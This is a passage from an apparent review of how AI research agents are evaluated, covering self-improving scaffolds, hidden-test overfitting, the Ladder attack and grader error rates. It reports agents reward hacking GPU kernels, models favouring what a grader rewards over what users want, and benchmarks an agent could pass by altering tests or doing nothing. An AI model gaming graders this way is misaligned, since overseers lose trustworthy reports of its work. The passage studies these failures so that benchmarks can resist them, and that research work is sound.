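| Version from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Final version, step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

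The final version beat the starting agent on all four, which is good evidence that the rewrites did more than fit the selection tasks. Its lead over the production agent was large on ALE-Bench, but only about one standard error on MLE-bench and much less than one on FML-bench. The version from step 47 did slightly better than the final one on MLE-bench and weather, so the last two accepted rewrites did not clearly help outside the selection suite.

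Srikanth and colleagues place the first three benchmarks in the same families as the selection tasks. Only the weather task tests transfer to a new family, and it is a single task with three runs per agent. The two evolved agents found the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods in all six runs and ended with almost the same score. The starting agent and the production agent each found a comparable solution in at most one run out of three. The weather column therefore mostly measures how reliably each agent finds one improvement. The evolved agents' reliability is encouraging, but an agent with different habits might have been just as reliable on this task and worse on the next.

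The gains also held with a different model. On ALE-Bench, with a larger budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash in the final scaffold scored 1858, while the much stronger Fable 5 in the starting scaffold scored 1796. On MLE-bench, however, the final scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's score.

Three or even ten runs per task can show that this agent is better than the one it grew from, but not how often the procedure produces such an agent. Each complete eight-day run counts as only one observation of that. Two more runs produced two and four accepted rewrites, so the grade can rise repeatedly, but the team tested only agents from the main run on the outside benchmarks.

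The experiment also cannot show that the mixture of task families made the gains transfer. Srikanth and colleagues chose varied tasks because they expected variety to favour general improvements over tricks, but they report no run in which they selected agents on one family alone. Selecting only on Kaggle contests might also have produced shorter prompts that helped just as much with weather. A direct test would repeat the procedure several times with both single-family and mixed suites, keep the number of tasks and the budget equal, and compare the resulting agents on the same outside benchmarks. The experiments with automated alignment researchers, discussed below, compare optimising one benchmark with optimising several.

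The title's claim of recursive self-improvement also needs more evidence. For the process to accelerate, an improved agent must be better at improving agents. The team put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps and compared it with the production agent in the same role. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step 47 version and 0.782 with the production agent. The team calls the result inconclusive, and more runs would have been very expensive.

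### Less reward hacking on kernels

Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on a task family outside the selection suite. The agents had to write faster kernels, which are small programs that carry out operations on a graphics processor, and they saw how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network and measured how much of the speedup remained.

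A case counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either lost over half of this gain in the training program or crashed there. The rate of reward hacking was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the final version. Weco's production agent also had a rate of 39%.

These percentages come from 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so the number of cases fell from 21 to 12. If the combinations were independent, the 24-point difference would have a standard error of about 11 points, so the decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The final version had only three fewer cases than the production agent, which could easily be chance.

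The measure also includes failures where the agent didn't intend to mislead anyone. For example, an agent might write a kernel that is fast for the input size in the test but slow for the sizes used in training. And a kernel can count as reward hacking only if it is faster in isolation, so an agent that sped up fewer kernels would also have a lower rate.

The decline may come from a fixed reminder in the final agent's prompts that private data will decide the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they prohibited cheating in the instructions. Srikanth and colleagues mention such safeguards as a possible explanation, but they did not remove them one at a time to test this.

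### Does one search strategy win everywhere?

FML-bench can show whether a good strategy for one kind of research is good for others. Its 18 tasks cover ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and causality. Zou and colleagues compared six agents that used the same model and code editor, so the agents differed only in how they chose what to try next. On average, the simple hill-climber, Autoresearch, scored almost the same as the best tree search, The AI Scientist v2, with both at about 0.19.

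The agents' results on individual tasks differed widely, and each of the six agents had the highest average on at least one task. On a privacy task, the hill-climber improved the result by 0.575 of the measure's range, while OpenEvolve, which maintains a population of competing programs, improved it by 0.032. On a task about learning from unlabelled images, the hill-climber came last with 0.003 and the tree search came first with 0.113.

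The subject of a task does not reliably predict which strategy will perform best. FML-bench has two tasks about learning from unlabelled images, and the hill-climber ranked first on one and last on the other. It also ranked first on one of the two continual learning tasks and fifth on the other.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the relevant difference is how often a small change raises the score. A hill-climber rejects every version that is not an immediate improvement, so it makes steady progress when many small changes help but gets stuck when hardly any do. A tree search can keep working on a version that is slightly worse for now. When the researchers divided the tasks by how common small improvements were, the hill-climber ranked first where they were common and sixth where they were rare.

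They used this finding to build AdaptiveSearch, an agent that begins as a hill-climber and switches to several parallel branches when it stops making progress. It averaged 0.208, the best result so far on the 18 tasks. But the researchers designed it after seeing the other agents' results on these tasks, so its lead of 0.015 may partly reflect design choices that suit them. Srikanth and colleagues left AdaptiveSearch out when they compared Weco's production agent with others on FML-bench, because its designers had also made the benchmark. Weco is also linked to the benchmark, since one of the AIDE² researchers co-authored FML-bench.

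### Training on generated tasks

AIDE² changed an agent's scaffold but not its model. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) instead trained models and kept the scaffold fixed. They had GPT-5 propose 1,000 research topics, find a public dataset for each topic that needed one, and write the starting code and scoring program. After automatic repairs, 555 tasks ran from start to finish. GPT-5 then attempted these tasks many times. The researchers kept about 17,000 complete attempts that met their performance filters and trained smaller models to imitate them.

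The trained models were tested on three outside suites. On MLGym, a set of machine-learning tasks, the overall score rose by 5.7% for the model with 4 billion parameters, 9.1% for the one with 8 billion and 5.9% for the one with 14 billion. On MLAgentBench, the same models' average normalised scores rose from 0.000 to 0.101, 0.044 to 0.215 and 0.126 to 0.420. The trained models also did better on the third suite, whose single task is tuning the training program of a small language model.

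Each MLGym and MLAgentBench average comes from three runs whose results differ considerably. The largest model's gain of 0.294 on MLAgentBench is a little over twice its standard error, and the middle model's is only about 1.3 times its standard error. However, all six averages rose, so luck is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

Cai and colleagues checked whether the generated tasks were too similar to the test tasks. No sequence of eight words appeared in both sets of descriptions. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, six of the 555 generated tasks scored above 0.6 against any test task, and none scored above 0.7.

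This rules out copied descriptions, but the generated tasks also used MLGym's format for reading files, running commands and submitting results. The researchers acknowledge that practice with this format may explain part of the MLGym gain, but they cite the other suites as evidence that it can't explain all of it. The change in the models' failures fits this view. Before training, the models mostly failed by repeating the same useless edits until they ran out of attempts. Afterwards, they most often failed by submitting an answer in the wrong format.

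Not getting stuck is useful in almost any family of programming tasks, so this habit may well transfer. Stronger models may already have it, in which case the same training would help them less. The researchers compared base models and ways of filtering the attempts, but they did not compare varied tasks with an equal number of similar ones. Their results, like those of AIDE², therefore cannot show how much the variety contributed.

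### Agents that remember earlier tasks

An agent can also acquire habits during the test itself, if it keeps its notes and code from one task to the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much this helps, using five agents and nine task families. Each family was a stream of three to five related tasks. In one stream, the agent had to find equations that become simpler after a change of coordinates. The researchers included an equation without the expected symmetry to see whether agents would check for the symmetry or assume it.

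Every agent went through each stream in two ways, either keeping its conversation, files and results from one task to the next or starting each task afresh. It usually had 30 minutes per task, and the researchers scored all its submissions on hidden data afterwards.

After a quarter of the time, the agents with memory led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average lead had fallen to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points higher with memory, while the other four agents' scores differed by less than one point.

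Most of the early lead came from submitting a valid solution sooner, because an agent scores zero until it does. With memory, Kimi K3 reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier. If that solution scores 70, the head start adds 9.2/30 × 70, or about 21 points, to the average score over the half hour. Kimi's measured gain was 21.3. When Qin and colleagues measured only improvement after the first valid solution, by starting the clock there and subtracting that solution's score, memory no longer gave any agent an advantage.

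Memory sometimes did harm. In another experiment, where the agents received only written summaries of earlier findings, very specific summaries led Sonnet to stay with a weaker type of model. In other cases, agents applied a lesson from one task too strictly to the next.

Most of these comparisons use only one pair of runs. The researchers repeated the runs three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its gain in average score over time varied by up to 7.1 points. They describe this variation as small, but it is larger than the agent's average gain of 6.1 points. The 24.0-point lead is too large to dismiss as variation between runs, but the final lead of 1.2 points may be noise.

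Whether researchers should allow this kind of carry-over depends on what they want to know. A company that keeps an agent on related projects for months would like it to learn from them, and a test that resets the agent before every task cannot measure that learning. Qin and colleagues measure it by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without memory. Their streams stay within one family, so the result applies to new tasks in that family, not to new families.

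In an ordinary benchmark, carry-over between tasks is a confound. If one agent keeps its notes and another does not, the difference in their scores reflects practice as well as ability. The order of the tasks also matters, and a lucky discovery on the first task can raise the scores on all the others, which lowers the effective number of tasks. The memory may also contain answers, as the folders from earlier ResearchGym runs did for Claude Code.

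### Varied training and reward-seeking

Developers can try to prevent narrow habits by training agents on more varied tasks, but this may encourage them to work out what the grader rewards and supply it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

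Suppose a model makes 10,000 practice attempts. If they all concern one task, a trick for that task and a general habit of seeking high scores from the grader can each be strengthened 10,000 times. If the attempts are split equally among 100 tasks, training can strengthen each task's trick only 100 times, but it can still strengthen the general habit 10,000 times. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis, because in it reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

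Evidence from real models is mixed on whether more training increases reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught them that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. The later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. Both studies compared models with more and less training, so they do not test whether training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely.

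The fall in reward hacking in AIDE² is compatible with the prediction. AIDE² never trained the model, and it accepted a rewrite only if the private scores improved, so a trick that raised only the visible scores brought no advantage. The system would also have accepted a rewrite that raised the private scores without improving the work. A trick that worked on all three task families would have raised the grade most.

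## Repeated scoring and hidden tests

A hidden test loses some of its value each time someone uses its score to decide what to do next. Srikanth and colleagues chose among AIDE²'s rewrites using private scores that the research agents never saw. The winning score in such a search can reflect luck as well as information about the test data that leaked through earlier scores.

### The best of many noisy scores

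In the leaf example, if forty classifiers each had a true accuracy of 83%, the highest score among them would be about 85.5% by luck. With 150 classifiers, it would be about 86%. More generally, if the errors in the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods will on average look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it is.

This bias grows slowly with the number of methods, and with 1,500 it would be about 3.4 standard deviations. It shrinks as the test set grows, to about one point for 150 classifiers and 10,000 photographs. If some methods are better than others, the winner is still likely to be a good one, but its score is too high. Scoring the winner once on fresh data removes the bias.

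### When attempts depend on earlier scores

Chance can distort scores more if the agent uses earlier scores to design later attempts, which statisticians call adaptive reuse. Suppose a grader scores k submissions on n test items, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent fixes all its submissions in advance, the largest error grows roughly as √(ln k / n). If submissions depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k / n). For n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, these formulas give about 0.03 and 0.3, ignoring constants. An agent that submits every two minutes reaches 1,000 submissions in about 33 hours.

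*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that produces the faster growth without learning anything about the problem. Suppose a test has 10,000 items, each with a yes-or-no label. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, keeps the 500 or so that score above 50%, and combines them by taking the majority answer for each item. The kept lists are right about 50.4% of the time on average, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The combined list would score about 57%, while the best single list would score only 51.6%. With 10,000 lists, the combined list would score about 71% and the best single list 51.9%. On new items, the combined list would still be right half the time.

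Only the last submission in this attack depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step can be enough. An analyst can also overfit this way unintentionally. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes someone who picks out the foods that happen to correlate with blood pressure in a dataset, then uses the same data to test a model built from those foods. The model can appear significant even if none of the foods is actually related to blood pressure. An agent that keeps hundreds of small changes because each one raised the visible score may likewise accumulate gains that are due to chance.

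### Ways to protect the test

The safest remedy is to score the hidden test only once, at the end. This uses up data that could have trained the model, and the result cannot guide further work without spoiling the test. Using fresh data for every adaptive question requires an amount of data that grows in proportion to the number of questions, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. As a compromise for a series of contests, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning each into validation data after its round.

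Kaggle limits how often contestants may submit and, to some extent, how precise their scores are. With 10,000 test items, a limit of ten submissions keeps √(k / n) at about 0.03. Such limits slow feedback, and an agent will rely more on its own validation data, which it can use without limit and so overfit.

The reusable holdout allows many more questions. In the version in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), the analyst works freely with the training data, but only a program can read the holdout data. For each model, the program compares the average scores on the two sets. If they are close, it reports only that. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns an estimate with random noise added. The noise limits how much any single item can affect the answer, so the analyst cannot learn the quirks of the holdout data.

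The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as it rarely has to give the noisy estimate. The number of noisy estimates it can give grows only roughly with the square of that size. This limit could seriously restrict agents that train large neural networks. Such a network may be almost perfect on its training data, in which case nearly every question would require a noisy estimate and count toward the limit.

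Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. Most submissions then reveal very little about the test data. The worst error in the best score grows no faster than (ln(kn) / n)^(1/3), again leaving out constants. For 10,000 test items, the three formulas give:

| Submissions | Fixed in advance | Adaptive, exact scores | Adaptive, Ladder |
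|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | no useful limit | 0.13 |

For ten submissions, the Ladder's guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary scoring, but it hardly changes as the number of submissions rises. The drawback is that agents learn nothing from small gains or failed attempts. In a practical version, the margin is one standard error of the difference between two submissions. If exactly one of two classifiers is right on 10% of the 10,000 items, that margin is 0.32 points, so the Ladder would hide a real gain of 0.2 points about two times in three. The drawback was small when Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, as the rankings hardly changed.

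Teams of agents could weaken this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Agents that share their scores should therefore submit through one account.

### Why Kaggle contests showed so little overfitting

In practice, repeated scoring has done much less harm than the worst-case formula allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, which supplies the scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. A submission that overfitted the public part should do worse on the private one.

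The public and private scores nearly always agreed. In the contest with the most submissions, contestants sent in 35,247 entries, and the public test set had 249,344 items. The formula √(k / n) gives 0.38 for these numbers, but the scores showed little sign of overfitting, even among the top 10% of entries. Across the contests, any overfitting typically inflated accuracy by less than one percentage point. The clear exceptions had unusual data, such as a public test set of 90 items or one that differed systematically from the private set. Based on the contests scored by accuracy, the researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting.

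Roelofs and colleagues did not test why they found so little overfitting, and some possible reasons depend on how people work. The 35,247 entries came from many teams, each with its own strategy. In the contest that Blum and Hardt used, 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, about nine each, whereas one agent can easily make hundreds. The weak-to-strong experiment with automated alignment researchers, discussed later, allowed unlimited submissions.

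Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, that contestants who use a score only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. A simple hill-climbing agent does much the same, though it may accept improvements of any size. An agent that studies every score and combines many submissions learns more about the test data.

A third possible reason concerns the methods that people and agents find, so it should hold for both. A successful strategy may consist of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate. If b bits are enough to describe any such strategy, there are at most 2^b of them. The formula for submissions fixed in advance then applies with k = 2^b, so the error grows only as √(b / n), no matter how many scores the agent received.

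Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this explanation on eight datasets. Agents built on Claude Opus worked for up to several hundred iterations and saw each model's validation score but not the validation data. On all eight datasets, scores on untouched data rose along with the validation scores. The researchers then had a model condense each improved strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens and gave it to a fresh agent, which had the training data but no validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. A fresh agent given an empty note did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt.

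The agents didn't need exact scores either. In another experiment, they learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, as in a one-bit version of the Ladder, and they did as well as before or slightly better on every dataset. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, only about 14 million different sequences of replies could lead to the seventh improvement. For 5,000 validation items, this limit guarantees with 95% confidence that the validation score is within 4.7 points of the true accuracy. On the five classification datasets, scores on validation and untouched data actually differed by at most 1.9 points.

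Bertran and colleagues also made the agents overfit. They gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For several datasets, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The agents often trained on the validation examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints their validation result was more than 10% better than their result on untouched data. Fresh agents working from short notes could not reproduce these gains. Because the researchers changed the prompt, access to the validation examples and some of the data together, the experiment cannot show whether an aggressive prompt alone would make an agent overfit when it sees only scores.

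Scoring hundreds of times therefore seems fairly safe when an agent chooses among familiar methods and the validation set has thousands of items. There is much less evidence about tens of thousands of scores, small validation sets or unusual methods. Results from automatic tuning programs, which also run long searches, suggest some caution. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting from the search in about 60% of runs. In the rest, the overfitting was usually mild, but some searches ended with settings that did worse on new data than the defaults.

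### What search agents showed on MLE-bench

MLE-bench turns 75 past Kaggle contests into tasks for agents. An agent has 24 hours to train models and submit predictions. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score on the hidden test would have placed high enough among the human contestants. The usual metric is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

Agents on MLE-bench have no public leaderboard. If a task comes without validation data, they have to set aside part of the training data themselves, as *MARS* (2026) explains. Human contestants did have a public leaderboard, and *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) suggests that a falling score on it may have warned them when they were overfitting their own validation data.

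Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, found that the lack of reliable scores affected agents' results. They ran search agents on MLE-bench Lite, a 22-task subset of MLE-bench. The validation scores of AIDE, the leading agent at the time, kept rising over the 24-hour run, but its hidden-test results levelled off and even fell slightly. The researchers also calculated that choosing each agent's final submission by its test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method.

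This figure overstates the harm from poor validation. Choosing the best test score from a large collection also selects for luck on the test, so the medal rate would rise even if the validation scores were as accurate as the amount of data allowed. Luck also explains part of the gain of about 10 points that agents would get if they could submit their three best candidates and count the best result.

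Toledo and colleagues called the problem overfitting. Several of them later tested another explanation in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They noted that the earlier agents had measured their own progress, often with a different split of the data each time. A lucky split or a bug in the scoring code could make a poor solution look excellent, and the agent would then build on it.

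AIRA2 instead scores every solution outside the agent's reach and splits the labelled data only once, with 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final submission. On 30 MLE-bench tasks, this protocol raised the average percentile rank, the share of human entries that an agent beats, from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72. When the agents scored themselves, the average barely changed over the same period, from 56.8 to 56.3.

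The protocol changed several things at once, so this comparison cannot show how much each one helped. But the researchers also tried choosing the final submission by the score that had guided the search. This worked almost as well as using the untouched 10%, and performance on the hidden test kept improving. If the agents had been overfitting to the search data, hidden-test performance should eventually have fallen.

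Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise, not memorisation, caused the earlier decline. This does not rule out every form of overfitting, because picking the best of many noisy scores is also a way to overfit, and fixing the split leaves that bias in place. Still, the result suggests that agents on these tasks had more to gain from reliable scoring than from strict limits on how often they saw a score.

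MLE-bench is still widely used, and in August 2026 *ScienceFlow* (2026) called it the de facto standard for testing agents on machine-learning engineering. But the best agents now have less room to improve on it. On the 30-task subset, Toledo and colleagues' agent, updated with Gemini 3.0, won medals in 25.8% of runs. By March 2026, CobraAgent had reached 78.9% under the same limits of 24 hours and one GPU. Even if the test data is hidden from the agents, many developers have repeatedly used scores from these same contests to compare versions of their agents.

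### Visible and hidden progress in AutoResearchExam

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, measures progress on both validation and hidden tests throughout a run. It has 29 open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as making a language model run faster on ordinary processors. Each agent has 24 hours and can submit any number of times. After every submission, it receives a validation score and the time remaining. Whenever a submission sets a new validation record, the environment also scores it on a hidden test but never shows the agent the result.

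The tasks use different measures, so Bespoke Labs converts each score to a reward between 0 and 1. A trivial baseline typically gets 0 and a strong reference solution 0.5. For measures with a known best value, the conversion depends on how far the agent has reduced the distance to it. Let d₀, d_ref and d be the distances left by the baseline, the reference and the agent. If the baseline's reward is 0, the agent's reward is

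u / (1 + u), where u = log(d₀ / d) / log(d₀ / d_ref).

If the baseline makes 20% errors, the reference 10% and the agent 5%, then u = 2 and the reward is 0.67.

The main result is the average hidden-test reward over time, which is the area under the reward curve divided by the length of the run. If the agent's chosen submission has reward rᵢ for a time Δtᵢ, and the run lasts T, the result is the sum of all rᵢΔtᵢ divided by T. An early gain therefore counts for more than the same gain near the end. The curve can fall, because a submission that sets a new validation record may score lower on the hidden test than the one it replaces, as happened to Claude Fable 5.1 on the language-model task.

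This measure depends on the time window. In a hypothetical example, agent A earns 0.5 after one hour and never improves, while agent B earns 0.3 after one hour and 0.6 after six.

| Length of run | A's final reward | B's final reward | A's area | B's area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 12 hours | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 24 hours | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

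Agent B has the better solution from hour 6 but does not lead on area until after hour 16. The real results were similar. GPT-6 Astra had the higher average hidden-test reward for about the first three hours, before Fable 5.1 overtook it. Fable 5.1 took much longer to lead on area, and was only narrowly ahead by hour 22. A 12-hour exam that ranked agents by area would have put Astra first, even though Fable 5.1 was already producing better solutions. Someone who needs a good solution quickly might reasonably prefer Astra, but the final reward matters more to someone who will use only the finished method.

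To compare visible and hidden progress, Bespoke Labs also calculates the area under the validation rewards and reports the relative gap between the two areas. A positive gap means the validation results were better. Zou and colleagues treat a positive gap in FML-bench as a sign of overfitting, but this is reasonable only if the two sets are equally difficult, since harder hidden cases can also produce a positive gap.

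One check is to measure the gap between visible and hidden scores for a solution that nobody tuned on the visible cases. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, made a similar comparison on a task about designing concrete buildings. The agents' gap was 0.107 larger than the gap for the best-known designs (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. The rest need not come from repeated scoring either. On another task, an agent sped up individual practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them all, and it measured its progress only on those programs.

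In AutoResearchExam, models that submitted more often did not do better. The correlation between the average number of submissions and the hidden-test area was −0.26, which is too weak to mean much with so few models. Submission counts also leave out some of the search, because Anthropic's models sometimes compared several variants on their own validation data before submitting one. They may have made many more choices than the official record shows.

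Another experiment supports the idea that useful strategies are short. Bespoke Labs condensed the lessons of earlier runs on 22 tasks into one-sentence hints and gave them to agents for 200-turn runs. Claude Opus 5's average hidden-test reward was 0.441 without a hint, 0.547 with one, and 0.592 after the full research run, so the hint produced about 70% of the full run's gain. For Muse Spark 1.3, the three figures were 0.403, 0.447 and 0.449, so the hint produced nearly all of the gain.

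## Graders that accept bad work or reject good work

Hiding the test data does not help if the grader then gives the wrong verdict. A grader is a measuring instrument with two error rates. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct submissions that it fails, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of incorrect submissions that it passes. For tasks with a pass-or-fail verdict,

observed success = true success × (1 − false rejections) + true failure × false acceptances.

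Suppose an agent really solves 20% of its tasks, and the grader has 5% false rejections and 10% false acceptances. The observed success rate is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.27. Eight of these 27 points come from failed work, so about 30% of the passes are false. With the same grader, other agents would get these results:

| True success | Observed success | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|
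| 2% | 11.7% | 84% |
| 20% | 27.0% | 30% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 78.0% | 3% |
| 98% | 93.3% | 0.2% |

False acceptances inflate scores most when true success is rare, because nearly all the graded work is failed work. If a grader accepts 10% of failed work and rejects 5% of correct work, an agent that solves 2% of its tasks will score about 12%, almost six times its true success rate. The same grader makes the score too low for an agent that solves more than two-thirds of its tasks, and a perfect agent would score only 95%.

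Anyone who knows both error rates can recover the true success rate by subtracting the false-acceptance rate from the observed success rate and dividing by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. In the example, this gives (0.27 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.20. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for model judges, with error rates estimated from a sample that people have labelled. The result depends heavily on those estimates. If the false-acceptance rate were 5% instead of 10%, the corrected rate would be 24%. People also mislabel some of the sample, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that these errors carry over into the estimated rates.

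The correction also assumes that the error rates stay fixed, but the false-acceptance rate depends on what agents submit. If a grader passes 10% of wrong submissions and its errors are independent, an agent that makes ten different wrong submissions has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. Hill-climbing therefore keeps wrongly accepted submissions along with real improvements. A false-acceptance rate measured on ordinary wrong answers will be too low for agents that optimise a score they can see, like those in AIDE²'s kernel tests.

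### The 2025 checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist based on problems found in a study of 17 widely used agent benchmarks. One part covers task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. This part's recommendations include clearing away files from earlier tasks, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach and freezing the environment at release.

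Another part of the checklist covers outcome validity, which means that a pass shows the agent did the task. The items depend on the type of grader. A grader that matches text should accept equivalent wording and reject an answer that lists every possibility. If the grader is a model, the builders need evidence of its accuracy. The rest concerns reporting, including whether the builders disclose known flaws and estimate their effect on scores.

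Zhu and colleagues then applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion. These are some of the errors they measured:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on deliberately impossible tasks | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
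| SWE-Lancer | The agent can alter the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Correctness 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and a model judge accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

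The sizes of these errors are not comparable, because the KernelBench and OSWorld figures show how far real results were off, while the τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what an agent could score by exploiting the flaw. On τ-bench, doing nothing beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%, but this does not mean that most of the GPT-4o agent's passes were false.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites. For one kind of attack, the grader looked for a trace in a log without checking that the attack had worked, which inflated success by 32.5 points. They also noticed that agents passed one check suspiciously often, and success rates fell by 10% when they closed the shortcut responsible.

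### Wrong answers, tolerances and model judges

A grader that compares results with a reference solution inherits any mistakes in it, as Spider 2.0's answer keys showed. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare the instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment of each task in ScienceAgentBench. The benchmark's 102 data-analysis tasks had already gone through several rounds of expert review, but the team still found 12 faults that its creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions and the reference solution used different data files. In another, the instructions required molecules in a chemical notation, but the grading script checked for drug names.

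The models caught some faults that experts had missed. In BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, one reference program dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models noticed this, but the experts who had revised the benchmark did not flag it. Tu and colleagues suggest that task writers get attached to their own solutions and assume their unstated choices are obvious.

Correcting such faults raised some models' scores on ScienceAgentBench and lowered others. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting both the grading scripts and the reference answers in a data-engineering benchmark let an agent pass 20 more of 203 items. Made separately, the two kinds of correction gained 19 items in total, so at least one item had both kinds of fault.

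Numerical results need a tolerance because a correct program may give a slightly different answer each time. Suppose builders run a reference solution three times, get 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and accept any score within the 95% prediction interval, which runs from about 0.76 to 0.86. If all three runs had scored 0.81, the interval would have no width, and the grader would fail a correct run that scored 0.812.

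Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, describes a similar problem with one of his tasks for Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks. The agent trains a model of word meanings in which "queen" minus "woman" plus "man" should land near "king". Over 25 runs, the rank of "king" among the nearest words varied from 1 to 40. A test that required a place in the top ten would fail some correct runs, while one that accepted the top 75 would pass all 25 but might also pass a badly trained model.

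Grading errors can also hide how close a benchmark is to being solved. On Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard*, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored far higher after researchers switched to a new scaffold and corrected a few grades by hand. They then declared the benchmark solved.

Model judges add errors that depend on the choice of model. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a judge from a different model family ranked the agents in the same order but gave scores about 11.5 points higher. Changing the judge would not have changed the winner, but it could have changed which agents reached a fixed pass mark. Bercovich reports that the next version of Terminal-Bench allows model judges only in rare cases, if the builders can show that the judges almost never make mistakes. Builders might do this by showing that several models always agree, though models can share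 a misconception. A model that grades a whole research paper has even more room for error.

### What audits found after repairs

The original SWE-bench asked agents to fix real bugs in public software, but some of its tests rejected correct fixes. To address this, OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts check each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of those 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

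The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code, such as a function name that did not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description had left out. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model often failed. It is at least 16%, since the auditors found 82 faulty tasks among the benchmark's 500 tasks.

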